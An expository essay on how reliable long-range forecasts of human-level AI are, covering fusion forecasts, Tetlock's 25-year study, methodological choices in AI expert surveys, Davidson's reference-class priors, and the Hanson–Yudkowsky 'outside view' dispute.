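Fusion is the standard example of a technology that keeps missing its forecast dates. In 1955 the physicist Homi Bhabha, who was presiding over the first United Nations conference on the peaceful uses of atomic energy, predicted that people would find a way to release fusion energy under control within two decades. In 1964 Gordon and Helmer's panel gave a middle date of 1986. Under the 30% rule, fusion had to arrive by 1981 for Bhabha's forecast to count as accurate, and by 1992 for the panel's. There was still no fusion power plant by about 2004, the panel's implied 90% year.

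In 1976, the U.S. Energy Research and Development Administration was more careful and published dates that depended on the budget. A demonstration reactor would run by 1990 with the largest budget, by 2005 with a moderate one, and never at the lowest level of spending. Actual spending ended up nearer the lowest path than the others, so nobody can say whether the 1990 date was wrong, though a scorer who ignored the budget condition would mark it as a failure.

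Money and a settled design do not guarantee a good forecast either. When the partners in ITER, an international experimental reactor in France, agreed to build it in 2006, they expected a first plasma in 2016. In 2024 its managers rescheduled the start of research to 2034. (The new milestone is somewhat more demanding than the old one, so the slip is a little less than it appears.)

Fusion is famous because it is late, so it is weak evidence of how often technologies arrive later than forecast. But it shows how far a forecast can miss even when physicists understand the basic process and agree on how to measure progress. So if forecasts of human-level AI turn out to be wrong by decades, that alone will not show that building it requires a different method.

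### Muehlhauser's objections

Luke Muehlhauser looked for evidence on long-range forecasting because Open Philanthropy relies on it when making grants. He concluded that it is difficult to learn much of value from past forecasting exercises.

His most basic complaint is that the forecasts are vaguely worded. One of the 1964 forecasts was that by 2000 automation would have advanced to "sophisticated, high-IQ machines". He asks whether a machine would count if it did well only on IQ tests, or if it beat people at chess. Even a precise forecast can be hard to check if nobody kept the right statistics. The forecasters also rarely gave probabilities, so nobody can check their calibration.

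A forecaster can get a high score by predicting easy things, and the only way to detect this is to compare the forecasts with a baseline, such as a poll of educated people at the time or a straight line extended from the existing data. Hardly any of the old forecasting exercises included a baseline. This is a serious problem for Kott and Perconti's score of 0.76, since nobody knows what an ordinary reader of military magazines would have scored. Mullins and Fye compared forecasts with random guesses, but Muehlhauser does not find their models of guessing convincing.

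He also points out that most of the forecasters had little reason to try hard, because nobody had a concrete plan to check their answers. Weak incentives may have made their forecasts worse than they could have been, whereas easy questions make forecasters look better than they are.

### Probabilities checked after 25 years

The psychologist Philip Tetlock avoided most of these problems by asking precise questions and recording probabilities. In his 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment*, experts struggled to beat well-informed people from other fields, and accuracy fell as forecasts looked further ahead. Most of the forecasts looked no more than five years ahead, and the book had no direct evidence on whether longer forecasts were futile. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023) make these points in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*,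 where they reject the book's reputation for showing that experts do no better than chimpanzees throwing darts.

A 2023 paper includes forecasts that Tetlock collected from small groups in 1988 and 1997. He asked each group how likely it was that particular countries would declare themselves nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also gave probabilities for border changes and secessions. By 2022, the outcomes were known for all these questions.

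The researchers used the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better, and someone who always said 50% would score 0.25. The researchers also scored a simple rule that gave every country the average rate of change. This rule was hard to beat because it used the true rate, which no forecaster could have known in advance.

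| Question | Years ahead | Specialists | Non-specialists | Average-rate rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear status | 5 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Nuclear status | 10 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| Nuclear status | 25 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| Borders | 5 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| Borders | 10 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| Borders | 25 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.17 |

On nuclear weapons, the specialists were still much more accurate than the other forecasters after 25 years. They had given an average probability of 72% to the countries that did declare themselves nuclear powers and 9% to those that did not. On borders, the specialists were no more accurate than the others, although both groups did slightly better than the rule.

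Some people can therefore forecast some things a quarter of a century ahead, but the evidence is thin. There were only 15 nuclear specialists across the two years, and only three countries, India, Pakistan and North Korea, changed status. Tetlock and colleagues had also picked variables that change slowly, and they admit to "loading the methodological dice". The questions were about which states would acquire a weapon that already existed. Predicting when someone will invent a new technology may be much harder.

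Their results on nuclear war are more comparable to AI forecasting, which also concerns a single event. In 1997 the nuclear specialists put the chance of a nuclear weapon being used in combat within ten years at 5%, and the other forecasters put it at 13%. No nuclear weapon was used, so the specialists scored better, but the ranking would have been reversed if one had been.

### Using the record as a yardstick

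The record shows that long-range technology forecasts commonly miss by many years. Under the 30% rule, between about one in seven and a little over one in three succeeded. Because that range is so wide, the record is much less reliable as a standard for judging AI forecasts.

If a sample of old AI forecasts all failed under the 30% rule, the sample could be small and still suggest that AI is harder to forecast than other technologies, depending on the normal success rate. If that rate is 37%, seven failures in a row would happen by luck less than 5% of the time. If it is 14%, it would take twenty failures to reach the same threshold. Both figures assume that the forecasts are independent, which they may not be, because people who forecast AI tend to read one another's work.

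## Expert surveys

Expert panels had the worst record of the methods Mullins compared, although nearly all the evidence came from one report. Many of the most widely quoted dates for human-level AI still come from surveys. Researchers have to decide whom to ask, how to word the question and how to combine a few thousand answers into one year, and some of these decisions change the result by decades.

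### Whom to ask

AI Impacts treats anyone who publishes at a leading AI venue as an expert. For its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, it listed everyone who had published at six such venues in 2022 and found email addresses for 20,066 of them. It offered payment to a random 1,003 and none to another 1,003, compared the response rates, and then offered everyone $50. In total, 2,778 people replied, 15% of those whose addresses worked.

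A low response rate distorts a survey only if the people who reply think differently from those who don't. Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, argues that any such bias is small. She explains in *FAQ*, her guide to the method, that the invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", so researchers worried about AI had no special reason to accept. Respondents who had hardly thought about the social impact of smarter-than-human machines also gave the same median chance of human extinction as everyone else. That check is reassuring about the risk answers but doesn't cover the dates. The known bias makes the forecast dates slightly late, because researchers who took their first degree in Asia were less likely than average to reply, and those who did expected HLMI sooner.

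Forecasts depend much more on who is asked. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes a group of forecasters, half of whom expected HLMI by 2030 and 90% by 2040, and loosely characterises them as junior AI professionals. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, October 2026) reported that 91% of Anthropic staff expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of American adults. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* and found academics more sceptical about explosive growth than researchers at frontier companies.

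AI company staff may expect faster progress because they see more evidence, or because people who expect fast progress are more likely to join an AI company. The same doubt applies to fusion researchers' forecasts, since a physicist who thinks fusion will never work has little reason to spend a career on it.

### Asking for a year or a probability

AI Impacts asks each respondent for three points on a curve showing the chance of HLMI over time, in one of two formats. In the fixed-probabilities format, the respondent gives the number of years until the chance of HLMI reaches 10%, 50% and 90%. In the fixed-years format, the respondent gives the chance that HLMI will exist within 10, 20 and 40 years. Someone with a clear view should describe the same curve in either format.

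Adamczewski (2024) published the raw answers to the 2023 survey in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*. People asked for the number of years until a 50% chance gave a median answer of 20 years. People asked for the probability within a given number of years gave a median of only 30% for 20 years and 50% for 40 years. AI Impacts assigned the question formats at random, so the two groups should have held similar opinions.

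In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues fitted curves to answers from two ways of asking the question. One format gave a 50% chance of human-level AI within 17 years (about 2040), and the other gave the same chance within 34 years (about 2057). They combined the two to get 24 years, the source of the much-quoted date of 2047.

The effect of question format also appears when AI Impacts asks when machines will be able to do the job of a shop assistant, so it has little to do with the strangeness of forecasting a mind. When asked how likely this was by given years, the median respondent gave a 50% chance by 2043. When asked for the year in which the chance would reach 50%, about 85% of respondents gave 2043 or earlier.

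### From three points to a curve

AI Impacts next fits a full curve to each respondent's answers. It uses the gamma distribution, a family of curves that start at zero and can have a long tail to the right. A gamma curve has two parameters, so it can pass through any two of a respondent's points but usually not all three. AI Impacts therefore picks the curve with the smallest total squared error, Σ(*p* − *q*)², where *p* is the probability the respondent gave and *q* is the curve's value at the same date.

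A fitted gamma curve can badly misrepresent an individual's answers. One respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, and the fitted curve gave 99.98%. The fitting formula barely penalises this error because it is only ten percentage points, but it reduces the respondent's doubt from one in ten to about one in 5,000. Adamczewski replaced the gamma curves with flexible ones that pass through all three points. The combined forecast hardly changed, because most of the original fits were acceptable.

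### Combining the curves

Suppose a survey has three respondents. Ada expects human-level AI soon, Ben expects it around the middle of the century, and Cora doubts she will live to see it. The last two columns combine their answers in different ways.

| By the end of | Ada | Ben | Cora | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 50% | 4% | 0% | 18% | 4% |
| 2040 | 88% | 17% | 0% | 35% | 17% |
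| 2050 | 95% | 34% | 6% | 45% | 34% |
| 2055 | 97% | 42% | 11% | 50% | 42% |
| 2060 | 98% | 50% | 14% | 54% | 50% |
| 2080 | 99% | 75% | 30% | 68% | 75% |
| 2100 | 99% | 90% | 45% | 78% | 90% |

The mean reaches 50% in 2055 and the median in 2060, but the two curves differ far more at the ends. The mean gives an 18% chance by 2030 and the median 4%, a difference that would matter a great deal to a government deciding whether to prepare now. By 2100 the median is higher than the mean, because Cora's doubts lower the mean while the median follows Ben's forecast. For every milestone Adamczewski plotted, the median likewise started below the mean and later overtook it.

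Averaging the years instead is a bad idea. If Cora reaches even odds in 2110, the average of the three even-odds years is 2067. If she changes her answer to the year 3000, the average rises to 2363, even though Ada and Ben have not changed their answers. Similarly, when respondents in the real survey said how long it would take for FAOL to become 90% likely, the median answer was 100 years and the mean was about a million years.

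Another method averages odds, which are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. The analyst multiplies the respondents' odds together, then takes the square root for two people, the cube root for three, and so on. This gives more weight to extreme opinions. If one person says 10% and another says 1%, the ordinary mean is 5.5% and the odds method gives about 3.2%. If the second person says 0.1% instead, the mean falls only to 5.05%, but the odds method gives about 1%. Adamczewski could not use it on the survey because many respondents had answered 0% or 100%, and a single zero makes the result zero.

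The mean makes sense if each respondent is equally likely to be right, and it combines each person's own uncertainty with disagreement between people. Ben is unsure when AI will arrive, while Ada and Cora are each fairly sure about the near future but disagree with each other. Across all questions in the LEAP survey panel, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) attributes roughly half of the variation in experts' forecasts to each expert's own uncertainty and half to disagreement between experts.

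### How far the choices move the answer

Adamczewski's summary of the 2023 survey differs from the published one mainly because he used the median of the curves and pooled the answers about HLMI and FAOL, giving them equal weight.

| Analysis of the 2023 survey | 20% chance by | 50% chance by | 80% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, mean of curves | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| FAOL, mean of curves | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
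| Both pooled, median of curves | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

(His table has 2110 for FAOL where the published median is 2116.) The same replies can therefore give a headline year of 2047 or 2073. Most of that difference comes from pooling the questions, because his method gives nearly the same median year as the original for each question alone. Switching from mean to median matters more at the ends of the curve. The FAOL mean does not reach 80% until 2843 because a minority of respondents gave FAOL a low chance even centuries from now.

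Adamczewski chose the median partly for convenience and has very low confidence that it is better than the mean. He is much more confident that a summary should show how widely experts disagree. On his pooled curve, the middle half of respondents gave full automation by 2048 a chance of between 1% and 60%. He would drop the single median year and report that experts think automation is unlikely (20%) by 2048 and likely (80%) by 2103.

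### The surveys since 2012

Müller and Bostrom ran the best-known early survey in 2012 and 2013. Its 170 respondents, many of whom had attended conferences on AGI or the theory of AI, gave a median year of 2040 for a 50% chance of human-level AI. The survey used a less demanding definition of human-level AI than later surveys did.

| Survey | People surveyed | Target | Year of 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
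| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | 170 | Most professions | 2040 |
| AI Impacts, 2016 | 352 | HLMI / FAOL | 2061 / 2136 |
| AI Impacts, 2022 | 738 | HLMI / FAOL | 2060 / 2164 |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | 2,778 | HLMI / FAOL | 2047 / 2116 |
| LEAP, spring 2026 | Experts | AGI, by panel vote | 2050, if before 2100 |
| LEAP, spring 2026 | Superforecasters | AGI, by panel vote | 2047, if before 2100 |

In the AI Impacts surveys, each person answered only some of the questions. In 2023, 1,714 people forecast HLMI and 774 forecast FAOL.

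The forecast for HLMI moved by one year between 2016 and 2022, then by thirteen years in the sixteen months to October 2023. OpenAI released ChatGPT during those months. AI Impacts also invited researchers from six publication venues instead of two, but researchers from the new venues gave similar answers to those from the old ones, so the change of sample probably does not explain the shift.

The size of the shift is odd, however. Respondents placed HLMI 37 years away in 2022 and 24 years away in 2023, a fall of about 35%. The distance to FAOL also fell by about 35%, from 142 years to 93. Over the same period, their dates for 32 narrower tasks moved only one year earlier on average. The match between the two larger shifts may be a coincidence, but it is what one would expect if researchers had a general feeling that AI had come closer and shortened every distant date in proportion, without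 working out which jobs the new systems would affect.

AI Impacts repeated the survey in December 2024 and released the results in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers: uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought*. A delay of 21 months is long in this field. Todd notes that the median respondent expected AI to take until about 2054 to solve an open mathematical problem like the Millennium Prize problems. OpenAI announced an AI-generated solution to one of these, the Navier–Stokes problem, in the month the results came out.

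LEAP's median date of 2050 for AGI assumes that the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and the median expert gave that only an 80% chance. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that, on that assumption, the median answers were a 25% chance by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Someone who held exactly these views would give AGI by 2050 only a 0.8 × 50% = 40% chance. Their overall probability would reach 50% when the conditional probability reached 62.5%, which is halfway between the figures for 2050 and 2065 and so falls around 2057. The superforecasters also gave 80%, so the same correction would move their date of 2047 later too.

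LEAP's definition of AGI leaves out physical work, which HLMI includes, so its date ought to be earlier. Instead, it is later than the HLMI date from 2023, even though the LEAP survey took place after more than two more years of rapid progress. LEAP's standard is stricter in other respects, because AI must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile and the panel must agree that it has. Alternatively, LEAP's experts may be more cautious than the average author of a conference paper.

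### Two nearly identical targets, 69 years apart

In 2023, respondents put high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) in 2047 and full automation of labor (FAOL) in 2116, a gap of 69 years. The gap had been 75 years in 2016 and 104 in 2022. Among people who answered in the fixed-years format, the median chance was 50% that machines could do every task within 40 years and 10% that they could do every occupation within 50 years. This difference is hard to justify, because an occupation seems to consist entirely of tasks.

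AI Impacts assigned the questions at random, so the gap between the HLMI and FAOL forecasts does not come from asking different kinds of people. Grace and colleagues do not know the cause, but they point to two differences in the questionnaire. Only the HLMI question included the assumption that science would continue without major disruption. And before the FAOL question, respondents had to estimate when truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers would be automated, then name an occupation they expected to be among the last automated and estimate a date for it too.

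This second difference seems the more promising explanation. Someone who has just imagined the hardest job to automate will naturally treat that job as the obstacle to full automation, while someone asked about "every task" may picture a generally capable machine and never consider the hard cases. If so, the later date came from more thought, which is a reason to take it more seriously than most people do. Adamczewski looked at seven papers that cited either result from the 2023 survey, and found that six gave only the HLMI date and one gave both.

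Grace and colleagues derived a third estimate from the survey. They asked respondents how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area of AI had covered since they started working in it, then extrapolated that rate. The median projection was 19 years, close to the 24 years for HLMI and far below the 93 for FAOL. However, the projection assumes steady progress, and each respondent considered only their own area.

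In *AI Impacts Survey*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz considers many of the answers incoherent. Respondents gave a median chance of only 10% that, within two years of HLMI, machines would be vastly better than people at every profession. He objects that machines able to do everything better than people would be vastly better from the start. His objection goes too far, since a machine could meet the definition of HLMI by being only slightly better and cheaper than people at the last few tasks. It is much stronger against the gap between the HLMI and FAOL forecasts, because the definitions leave so little room for one.

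Adamczewski suggests that a purist might call expert opinion on the question "undefined or unstable" rather than divided. A researcher with a settled view of when machines will do all human work would not change it by 69 years because a question used the word "occupations". Most respondents probably have no settled view and form an estimate while answering.

The answers differ in consistent ways. Forecasts for full automation of labor (FAOL) are always later than those for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), and the fixed-years format always gives later dates. If the wording adds the same bias each year, a survey can still show a change of opinion. The shift towards earlier dates between 2022 and 2023, which appeared for both targets, is therefore better evidence of what researchers think than either date itself, 2047 for HLMI or 2116 for FAOL.

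### When experts are reliable

The psychologist James Shanteau argued in 1992 that the quality of expert judgement depends heavily on the task. Weather forecasters, livestock judges and chess masters tend to judge well, while stockbrokers, parole officers and clinical psychologists tend to judge badly. The first group see similar cases repeatedly, soon find out whether they were right, and can break a problem into parts. Shanteau also thought that experts judge physical things better than human behaviour, and do better when what they are judging does not change.

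Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala applied these conditions to AI forecasts in 2012, in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*. Forecasters of human-level AI do badly on nearly all of them. The event will happen at most once, so there are no repeated cases. Armstrong and Sotala put particular weight on feedback, which may come too late to help: a researcher who names a date thirty years away may retire before learning the result. They were more hopeful about breaking the problem into parts, because that is partly up to the forecaster. Listing the steps towards human-level AI and estimating each one gives other people something to check, even if the final date is wrong.

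Feedback on short-term forecasts has improved since then. AI systems now pass measurable milestones every few months, and projects such as LEAP record probabilistic forecasts of them, so researchers can check whether they usually underestimate or overestimate progress over the next year or two. They still get no feedback on their forecasts of how long it will take to get from a coding milestone to a machine that can do every job, which is what most of the disagreement about dates is about.

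### Quantum computing as a comparison

Quantum computing is a useful comparison because, as with human-level AI, no one has yet built a large, reliable quantum computer, and experts regularly forecast when someone will. The Global Risk Institute, a Canadian organisation that works on risks to the financial system, has published a survey called the *Quantum Threat Timeline* every year since 2019. The survey asks a few dozen specialists how likely it is that someone will build a quantum computer that could break RSA-2048, a widely used encryption standard, in 24 hours or less. They give a probability for each of several periods, from 5 to 30 years.

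The specialists disagree widely here too. Some put the chance within ten years below 5%, and others put it at about 50% or more. They choose from ranges of probability, so the institute calculates one average from the low end of each range and another from the high end. In the 2024 report, the average ten-year chance among 32 experts was about 19% using the low ends and 34% using the high ends, though the question was the same. Every expert answers in the fixed-years format, so the survey cannot show whether asking for years instead would produce earlier dates, as it does for AI.

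The ten-year averages also drift. They were about 17% and 31% in 2023 and slightly higher a year later. But each survey's ten-year period ends a year later than the previous one's, so the averages would rise slightly even if nobody had changed their mind. The two surveys show no change comparable to the thirteen-year jump in the AI forecasts.

The quantum survey's clearest advantage is its well-defined target, a machine that can break the code within a day. Specialists can work towards a date from the number of qubits needed and the error rate those qubits must reach. The survey also avoids the gap between tasks and occupations in the AI surveys. Its respondents may still be wrong about the date, but they are much more likely to be forecasting the same event.

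Experts in all these fields get good feedback on their technical work, but not on their predictions of when a technology will arrive. An AI researcher who changes how a model learns can find out within weeks whether the change improved it, and after years of this will have sound instincts about what to try next. But she has never seen human-level AI arrive, so she has had no practice at predicting when it will. Similarly, a fusion physicist who has spent thirty years confining plasma has had no practice at predicting when the first commercial fusion power station will open.

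## Choosing a reference class

Human-level AI has not yet been built, so a reference-class forecast of it relies on how other difficult projects turned out. In the 1970s the psychologist Daniel Kahneman joined a team writing a school curriculum on decision-making. Its members guessed that they would need between eighteen months and two and a half years, but they took eight years. After they had guessed, one of them, an expert on curricula, recalled that about 40% of similar teams had never finished and that none of the rest had taken less than seven years. He already knew this when he made his own guess, which was as optimistic as everyone else's.

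In 1979 Kahneman and Amos Tversky recommended that forecasters start from the outcomes of similar cases and then adjust for the details. Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large construction projects, turned this into a routine procedure. He and his colleagues found that rail projects had cost about 45% more than forecast on average, and in 2004 they worked out for the British government how much planners should add to a new estimate, even without knowing what will go wrong. A planner with a rail estimate of £100 million should budget £140 million for an even chance of staying within budget, or £157 million for an 80% chance.

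### One case, many classes

An undersea rail tunnel is both a rail project and a tunnel, but Flyvbjerg's team put rail in one class and bridges and tunnels in another. To have an even chance of staying within budget, the planner should add 40% to the cost estimate if the project counts as rail and 23% if it counts as a tunnel. The records are good and the engineers know exactly what they are building, but the planner still has to decide which figure to use.

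Every case belongs to many classes, and the outcome in question is more frequent in some than in others. Philosophers call this the reference-class problem. Choosing a narrower class helps only up to a point, because a class that matched the case in every detail would contain only that case. *The reference class problem is your problem too* (Hájek, 2007) argues that the problem also affects people who define probability as a degree of belief rather than a frequency, because they still have to decide which facts about a case to base that belief on. Forecasters of human-level AI therefore share this problem with everyone else, and the important question is how much their forecast changes from one reasonable class to another.

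### From a frequency to a date

Tom Davidson made the most thorough attempt to find out, in a 2021 report for Open Philanthropy. He imagined someone who went into isolation in 1956, when a workshop at Dartmouth College founded the field of AI. Each year this person learns how much effort has gone into AI research and that nobody has yet built AGI. Davidson defines AGI as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. He asked what this person should believe about AGI when 2021 arrives.

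The simplest answer comes from a rule that the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised to estimate the chance that the sun will rise tomorrow. After *n* years of failure, the chance of success in the next year is 1/(*n* + 2). By the end of 2020, researchers had failed to build AGI for 64 years, so the chance for 2021 was 1 in 66, and the chance of success by the end of 2036 was 20%. But the rule lowers the chance only for past failures. In 1956 there were none, so it would have given the researchers at Dartmouth a 50% chance of building AGI in their first year and a 91% chance within ten.

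Davidson starts instead from a much lower first-year chance, 1/*N*, which he takes from reference classes. After *n* failed years, the chance for the next year is 1/(*N* + *n*). To get the chance of success within *m* more years, he multiplies together the chances of failing in each of them and subtracts the result from 1. Almost everything in the product cancels, leaving:

1 − (*N* + *n* − 1)/(*N* + *n* + *m* − 1)

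With *N* = 300, 64 years without success and 16 years remaining, the probability of success is 1 − 363/379, or about 4%. With *N* = 100, it is 1 − 163/179, or about 9%. *N* is easy to interpret, since a forecaster who chooses 300 thinks there was an even chance in 1956 of success within 299 years.

With *N* = 300, 64 years without AGI reduce the annual chance only from 1 in 300 to 1 in 364, because someone who expected the work to take centuries learns little from a few failed decades. Davidson concludes that the failure so far cannot justify a probability of AGI by 2036 much below 5%. Anyone who goes lower must have thought from the start that AGI would probably take hundreds or thousands of years.

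Moving the start date back also makes little difference to the estimate if years are weighted by economic growth. People have tried to automate their work since ancient times, and counting failures from 5000 BC lowers the chance by 2036 to about 0.2% if a year in the Bronze Age counts as much as a year in the computer age. When Davidson weighted each year by its economic growth, the period before 1956 was equivalent to 220 modern years, and the chance with *N* = 300 was 2.7%.

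### The classes proposed for human-level AI

Davidson used four classes to choose *N*. The last column of the table puts his figures through the formula.

| Reference class | First-year chance | Chance of AGI by 2036 |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious technology that a scientific field is trying to build, cautious reading | 1 in 300 | 4% |
| The same class, optimistic reading | 1 in 50 | 12% |
| Transformative technologies that fields were trying to build in 2020 | Below 1 in 100 | Below 9% |
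| Technologies that transformed work and society | Below 1 in 130 | Below 8% |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | About 1 in 170 | 6% |

He considers ambitious research goals the most informative class. He lists 11 that scientists achieved, in a median time of 75 years. Because the list leaves out fields that failed, in his cautious reading he assumes only a 25% chance of success in the first century. The technologies in development in 2020 provide a check. If a forecaster applied the method to ten of them and gave each a high chance, she would be predicting a technological revolution every few years.

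The data on mathematical conjectures are the best of the four, but Davidson thinks they are the least relevant because proving a theorem is not much like building a mind. The old frequency may not even hold for mathematics now that AI has begun to solve famous open problems. Davidson settled on a range for *N* of 100 to 1,000, with 300 as his best guess, and called all four arguments fairly weak. *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (Epoch AI, 2022) notes that the choice of classes makes a very large difference to the result.

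Other people have proposed less favorable reference classes for AI. One blogger put belief in a "singularity", a sudden transformation of the world by machine intelligence, in the same class as every earlier belief in a coming new world, and gave that class a success rate of zero. Past predictions of human-level AI form a similar class, also with a poor record. But zero cannot be the right forecast, since that is the record of every technology before it arrives. These classes are better evidence of how much to trust forecasters than of how hard human-level AI is to build.

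The economist Robin Hanson chose a reference class with very different implications. He divides history into growth modes, long periods in which brains, populations or economies doubled at a roughly steady rate until a much faster mode began. *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter* (Yudkowsky, 2010) gives Hanson's figures, and the last column is calculated from them by division.

| Growth mode | Began | Doubling time | Doublings before the next mode |
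|---|---|---|---|
| Animal brains | 550 million BC | 34 million years | 16 |
| Human hunters | 2 million BC | 230,000 years | 9 |
| Farming | 4700 BC | 860 years | 7 |
| Industry | About 1730 | 58 years at first, now about 15 | Between 5 and 20 so far |

Hanson extrapolated that in the next mode the economy would double every one to two weeks. Simply dividing today's doubling time of 15 years by the earlier speed-ups gives between three weeks and three months. The industrial mode has already lasted about as many doublings as earlier modes, so a new one could begin at any time. Davidson's class of transformative technologies, which draws on similar history, gives a probability of less than 8% for human-level AI by 2036. Hanson has only three completed modes to extrapolate from, and none of them ended because of AI, so a forecaster who uses them to date human-level AI must also assume that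 AI will start the next mode.

### Counting effort instead of years

A year in which thousands of people work on AI should count for more than a year in which a dozen do. Davidson therefore tried two other definitions of a "trial", or attempt at AGI. A trial is a 1% increase in total researcher-years spent on AI in one definition, and a 1% increase in the compute used for the largest AI system in the other. He uses percentage increases because he thinks each doubling of effort brings roughly the same amount of progress.

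Measuring trials by the number of researchers instead of calendar years requires an estimate of how fast a typical field grows. The effective number of researchers in the United States grew by about 4.3% a year between 1930 and 2014. If AI research had grown at that rate, the chance of AGI by 2036 would have been 4%, the same as in the calendar-year version. But the number of AI papers had been growing by about 11% a year, so AI was getting through its trials faster than a typical field, which raised the chance to 8%.

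The compute version requires a way to convert between research and compute. OpenAI found that better algorithms cut the compute needed for one image-recognition test 44-fold in seven years, which is about five and a half halvings. Total researcher-years roughly doubled over the same period, so Davidson treated one doubling of research as equivalent to about five doublings of compute. He then had to guess how much developers would spend on the largest training run by 2036. He put the chance of AGI at 7% if they spent $100 million and 13% if they spent $100 billion. He also tried estimates based on the human brain, which raised his central figure for this version to 15%.

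| What counts as a trial | Low | Central | High | High, counting only from 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A calendar year | 1.5% | 4% | 9% | 12% |
| 1% more researcher-years | 2% | 8% | 15% | 25% |
| 1% more compute | 2% | 15% | 22% | 28% |

Davidson combined the three versions, giving each an initial weight of 30% and leaving 10% for the possibility that AGI is impossible. He then shifted weight away from versions that had expected AGI before 2020. His central estimate was an 8% chance by 2036, and other inputs he found plausible gave 1% to 18%. His central estimate for 2100 was 20%, so this forecast stays below 50% throughout this century, whereas the AI researchers surveyed in 2023 gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047.

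The result also depends on treating AGI as a single achievement. Davidson considered a case in which AGI requires several unrelated breakthroughs and a forecaster knows that three are still missing after 64 years of trying. Under Laplace's rule, which tends to give high estimates, each has a 20% chance of arriving by 2036, so the chance of all three is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8%. A forecaster who can list what AI still lacks may therefore reach a much lower figure than one who knows only that AGI has not arrived, as long as the missing abilities are independent. If one advance could supply all three, the chance stays close to 20%.

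### What the prior can still tell us in 2026

If 2026 ends without AGI, there will have been 70 failed years, with 10 left until the end of 2036. With *N* = 300, the chance of AGI by then is 1 − 369/379, or 2.6%. Six years earlier it was 4.2%, and it has fallen almost entirely because fewer years remain. The annual chance has barely changed, from 1 in 364 to 1 in 370. In those six years AI went from writing passable paragraphs to carrying out long software projects, but the formula would give the same 2.6% if AI had made no progress at all.

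Davidson deliberately left evidence about what AI systems could do out of his starting point, or prior, so that people could add it afterwards. In 2021 such evidence mostly pointed to later dates, because the best systems were far from AGI. He suggested that anyone who could rule out AGI before the end of 2025 should count those years as failures too, which lowered his central estimate for 2036 from 8% to 4.6%.

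Some of what has happened since does change the compute version's forecast. Davidson called $100 million a conservative guess for the largest training run by 2036. In 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said that training GPT-4 had cost more than that. The $100 billion assumption now looks more accurate, but a forecaster should not simply adopt the 13% that goes with it, because developers have already made some of the increases in compute behind that figure without producing AGI.

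A prior is still useful for showing how strong the other evidence must be. A 4.6% chance is odds of about 1 to 21, so someone who starts there and now gives AGI an even chance by 2036 must believe that the progress they have seen is about 21 times more likely if AGI arrives by then than if it doesn't. That is a demanding standard, though someone impressed enough by the last two years could think that AI meets it. Davidson accepts that a prior becomes pointless once direct evidence is good enough. For example, nobody needs a reference class to predict when the next iPhone will be released if Apple has announced the date.

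### The dispute over the "outside view"

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of advanced AI since around 2000, rejected using reference classes to forecast AI long before Davidson tried it. In *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts* (2005), a discussion on a futurist mailing list, he argued that an outside view needs past cases that are nearly interchangeable with the new one. Unlike the curriculum team, AI forecasters have no such cases. Yudkowsky also thought that a forecaster who picks a class after hearing the question will choose one that gives the answer she already favours.

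Hanson (2005), replying in the same discussion, thought this standard far too strict. He had suggested collecting predictions of events that the forecaster called unlike anything before, then checking how many came true and how long they took. Yudkowsky asked why he shouldn't use predictions by people whose names end in N instead. Hanson answered that any data can be analysed, and that even a crude comparison usually improves on detailed reasoning about a single case because such reasoning is so often wrong. He also quoted a warning from planning research that people treat their problems as unique even when they have information about similar ones.

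Five years later, Yudkowsky examined where the evidence for the outside view came from. In one experiment, Japanese students expected to finish their essays ten days before the deadline but finished one day before. When asked about earlier essays, they said they had finished those one day before too. Predicting the next essay is like drawing another ball from a barrel that has already produced many similar balls. Hanson's growth modes are not draws from one barrel, so the method's success with essays is not evidence that it works for growth modes.

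Yudkowsky called the resulting argument "reference class tennis". He could answer Hanson's class with his own, whose only earlier members were the origin of life and the appearance of human designers, and conclude that AI would change everything. If AI did change everything, people would say afterwards that it had resembled the origin of life. If the economy merely sped up, they would say that AI had resembled farming, and if nothing happened, a failed prophecy of the apocalypse. He objected most to people who named a class and then treated any further argument as showing off. In the comments, Hanson protested that he had spent years discussing the details of AI with Yudkowsky and had never tried to end the conversation.

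In *Taboo “Outside View”*, Kokotajlo (2021) listed the things he had heard people call an outside view, including trend extrapolation, deferring to experts, correcting for a suspected bias, and distrusting anything that sounds like science fiction. He guessed that only about a fifth of uses involved a reference class, although the good evidence for the outside view came from reference classes. He recommended dropping the phrase and naming the method instead, and cited Davidson's four classes as an example of proper use. One reader objected that people also misuse the word "truth", and that the remedy is to ask what they mean.

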